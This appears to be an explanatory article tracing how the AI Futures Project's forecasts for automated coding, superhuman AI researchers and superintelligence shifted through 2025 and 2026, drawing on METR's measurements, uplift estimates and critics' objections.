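Superintelligence is still possible when b is above 1, because companies keep adding chips. With Lifland's parameters, the median simulation takes about five years to get from AC to superintelligence, and 26% of simulations take less than a year. Fast takeoffs are more common when coding is automated early. Among simulations that reach SC in 2027, 35% have a b below the April value, twice the overall share. The same favourable parameters speed up progress before and after SC. Kokotajlo was not sure that early automation makes a fast takeoff more likely. He thought that if coding were automated late, companies would have far more chips by then, and takeoff might be very fast.

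### What the forecasters believed

Lifland's own median for AC was mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He had made a similar adjustment in April, and he now thought it had brought him closer to the truth. He allowed less for errors this time because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. In the model, data improves in step with algorithms, but that may not hold if AI-generated data is a poor substitute. His 80% interval for AC ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

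He adjusted the takeoff forecast in the other direction, raising the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. His reasons were that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and that companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. With these adjustments, his median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, while his median for AC was about a year and a half later. AGI here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

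Kokotajlo's parameters gave 2029 for AC, but he pushed the date to 2030. He agreed that caution favoured later dates, and he worried about relying so heavily on METR's trend. Nobody knew what shape the curve would take or what horizon an AC would need, and METR might be unable to measure horizons at all by 2027 because the tasks were becoming so long and expensive. He would have preferred to extrapolate measurements of coding uplift, but no reliable series existed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a later version of the model that uses uplift as one of three ways to set the requirement for AC.

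The model's forecast conflicted with his intuition that, given how far AI had come in the previous five years, "we just aren't more than 5 years away from the AC milestone". He had relied almost entirely on intuition for *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier forecast that had held up well. He saw two plausible obstacles, that AIs do not learn continuously from experience and that they need far more data than people do, but he was not convinced that AI had to overcome either to automate research. Still, he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. He also spread his forecast more widely, giving a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

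Kokotajlo added that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates. He planned to revisit the forecast within a few months and expected to move it earlier. A forecaster who expects to revise in one direction has reason to make some of that revision now, so his published median was probably a little later than all his information justified.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published the two authors' median dates for AGI alongside their earlier ones. Their medians had moved less than the model's date for a superhuman coder (SC).

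| Forecast | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SC, model with Lifland's median parameters | January 2027 | December 2031 |
| AGI, Lifland's own median | 2031 | January 2035 |
| AGI, Kokotajlo's own median | 2028 | December 2030 |

If the April medians fell in the middle of the year, Lifland's moved back by about three and a half years and Kokotajlo's by about two and a half. Lifland's median was already later than the April model's dates, so he had allowed for some of the errors the new model corrected. Both men had made most of the change by November, before the new model was released.

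Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's can also mislead. Lifland's median dates for AC and AGI were about three years apart, but his median estimate for the time between them was only about 15 months. Both the wait for AC and the step from AC to AGI could take very long, and these long tails make the median of the total longer than the sum of the two medians. Lifland's most likely year for AGI was still around 2028 or 2029, as was Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo told a reader of the group's blog that he still thought the AI 2027 scenario had the order of events basically right, but expected them to take "like two years longer or so".

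## January to November 2026: the dispute over the shift and the return to earlier dates

### The press reports of January

In January 2026 the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and other outlets reported that AI 2027 had changed its forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project published a correction because most of the articles had compared two different kinds of figure: 2027, which had been the most likely year in AI 2027, and the date that the new model gave with median parameters. The model's website showed results for Lifland's parameters by default, and several newspapers presented those as Kokotajlo's view. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror also implied that AI 2027 had been confident of that year.

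These mistakes made the change look much bigger than it was. Comparing the story's date for a superhuman coder (SC) with the new model's date suggests a delay of almost five years, about twice the shift in Kokotajlo's own median for AGI.

The group accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently shown its old medians or its new most likely year. It switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters and published a longer history of his and Lifland's medians. Kokotajlo's fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020, and Lifland's from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. The shift in late 2025 was small by comparison, but it went in the opposite direction from nearly all the earlier ones.

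### The shape of the curve

On the Alignment Forum, the argument was about the model itself, including how much its dates depend on superexponential growth. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a pure exponential moves the Automated Coder (AC) from 2029 to 2034, but if horizons double every four months, it gives 2030. The choice of curve therefore matters much more when doublings are slow than when they are fast.

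Early in 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its time horizons, which showed faster doublings. It used 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them took at least eight hours, up from 14. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Part of the drop came from the new tasks rather than from new models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

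The faster growth since 2024 could be the start of a superexponential curve or a one-time switch to a faster exponential. The 2026 results moved the forecasts earlier but did not settle which it was, and in August the authors wrote that people still disagreed strongly about it.

### The horizon an Automated Coder needs

Critics also thought the model required far too long a horizon for AC. Kokotajlo's figure was three years of human work at 80% reliability, and Lifland's was 125 years. Hardly any programming task takes one person even three years.

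On an exponential trend, this disagreement changes the predicted date less than one might expect. At a steady four months per doubling, lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3) and brings the date forward by about six months. Lowering it from 125 years to three removes 5.4 doublings, or about 21 months. With superexponential growth, the differences are smaller.

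Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one in April because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a judgement, and there was also evidence for a higher requirement. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If an AC has to manage one-year projects in real work, a ratio of 33 implies a requirement of 33 years on METR's tasks, which would take 20 months longer to reach at four months per doubling. The ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' general benchmark scores. But they support Lifland's reason for choosing such a high requirement, which was that METR's tasks are tidier than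 real ones.

### Calendar time or effective compute

Another dispute was about what to plot the horizons against. METR uses calendar time, and the AI Futures Model uses effective compute. The commenters cited the semiconductor industry, where the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, so a simple extrapolation over time would have worked well. One reply cited a 2013 study in which Nagy and colleagues tested forecasting rules on 62 technologies. Costs followed cumulative production only slightly better than they followed calendar time, because production itself tended to grow exponentially.

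As long as inputs grow steadily, both methods give the same forecast, and past data can hardly show which is better. Their forecasts differ when the growth of inputs changes. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave an example in February 2026. If events kept to 65% of the pace of the AI 2027 scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they used the model to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, the takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

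METR found that by November progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. A model based on effective compute can represent that change, but a fixed trend over calendar time cannot. However, Lifland had defended using effective compute mainly by arguing that a slowdown was coming.

### The revisions of February and April

The 65% figure came from grading AI 2027's measurable predictions for 2025, and it depends on how they are averaged. Grouping the predictions by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging them one by one gave 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. In July the authors raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August they put it between 70% and 90%.

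AI's help with research, or uplift, was furthest behind the scenario. One critic pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of the predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction were raising the average. The group attributed the gap mostly to having overestimated uplift at the start of 2025. Nine months later, uplift was the measure the group judged to be ahead of the scenario.

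The first large revision came on 2 April, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (These starting dates are a few months earlier than the ones they gave in December.) Their medians for AGI, defined as TED-AI, also moved about a year and a half earlier.

The main reason for the shift was that both now assumed horizons were doubling faster. They had previously used a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo lowered to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Besides METR's new version, they had results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which continued the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo's lower requirement for AC accounts for at most about six months of his shift. They also mentioned that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached an annualised revenue of more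 than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to AI company researchers who expected automated research even sooner, but noted that many others did not.

### Coding uplift as the main anchor

In August the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons, preferring to extrapolate coding uplift. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes two "huge weaknesses" of the old method, the same two the critics had attacked: nobody knows what finite horizon, if any, is enough for an AC, and the shape of the curve is disputed.

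An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version of the method extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Raising the requirement from 20 to the full model's figure of 32 adds only three and a half months, so an error about what an AC needs changes the forecast much less than it does with horizons.

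The present level of uplift matters more, and it is hard to measure. METR's second developer experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026. If uplift were 1.2, the calculation would give about 33 months instead of 21. The growth rate also depends on employees' reports, which had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these reports mean that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. Kokotajlo corrected for an unusually strong model, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, and then chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Exaggeration by employees would not distort the growth rate much unless it grew with their enthusiasm.

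The group also tried a method based on revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three separate forecasts would be, because the methods differ only in how they set the effective compute that an AC requires, and they share the rest of the model.

| Median for AC | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | late 2029 | early 2032 |
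| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, had a median of January 2029. The intervals remained very wide, with Lifland giving a 10% chance that AC would come after October 2070. The forecasts now explicitly assumed that AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by companies or governments would make the real dates later without making the forecasts wrong.

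### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, changed the forecasts most. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

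METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, though it thought causes other than AI had played a part in late 2025. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or the company may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy, and their tasks have clear answers, unlike much real work.

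Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers. The missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

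METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated the same day, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why doubling overall progress requires a far larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. If each normally contributes half and training compute stays on trend, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments.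 If these matter equally, tripling its rate through labour alone takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra gave a range of four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported a factor of 12.

### The forecast of 10 November

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly the same figure. They judged this to be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up that year, by a factor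 of 1.15 to 1.3, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Every author now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. A SAR can fully automate AI research, so that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The headline milestone had therefore changed from AC to SAR, which is harder to reach. Kokotajlo's forecast for SAR had moved earlier by a year or more, since in August he had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Comparing the new SAR date with his August median for AC, November 2027, hides this change because the two dates are almost the same.

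Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations as well as their full model:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste continues at the same rate | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures for the automation of research tasks | late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
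| Runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method kept only the model runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about as much as METR's findings implied. Those runs give the earliest date partly because AI keeps accelerating research in them, which most of the simple methods ignore. Also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May moved the date later. The observed speed-up had been very unlikely under the model, so the surviving runs are unusual, and they would share any mistake in the model's structure. The authors tried different parameters and changes to the model to find what had gone wrong, but they called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

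The methods are also not independent, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic, either through METR or from the company's own surveys and charts. Applying the same 80% share to METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers puts AI's contribution at about 1.3x instead of 1.7x, the top of Greenblatt's earlier range.

### Objections to the November forecast

Karthik Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. By 22 November, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thought people were updating too quickly. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips. In a model of Greenblatt's that Tadepalli used, software progress is proportional to

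labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling research compute alone makes software progress 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45) and overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this reasoning to put AI's share of the acceleration below half.

Tadepalli also doubted the reports of enormous uplift. The same model implies that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its best AIs. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 30% of the team's compute, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3x.

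The survey answer is a good reason to distrust polls in which staff report being 12 times as fast. The argument about compute is plausible, but it rests on what Anthropic ought to have done, since the public has no figures for its experiment compute. Even if it is right, AI may have been the reason the company bought or reassigned the chips. The cause matters for the forecast because growth that depends on more chips is harder to keep accelerating than growth that depends on better AI. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, revived the argument from the previous autumn that the acceleration might be temporary.

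Tadepalli's other objection is to the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR studied only AI research, and an AI that automates that research might still lack data for other kinds of work. This objection does not affect the forecast of SAR in 2027, but it weakens the case for TED-AI so soon after SAR.

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not all of it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also thought that much of the updating was overdue, because AI companies had been describing their internal pace for months. Both his forecast and the group's depend on nobody slowing down, and in the November post the authors urged the industry to pause.
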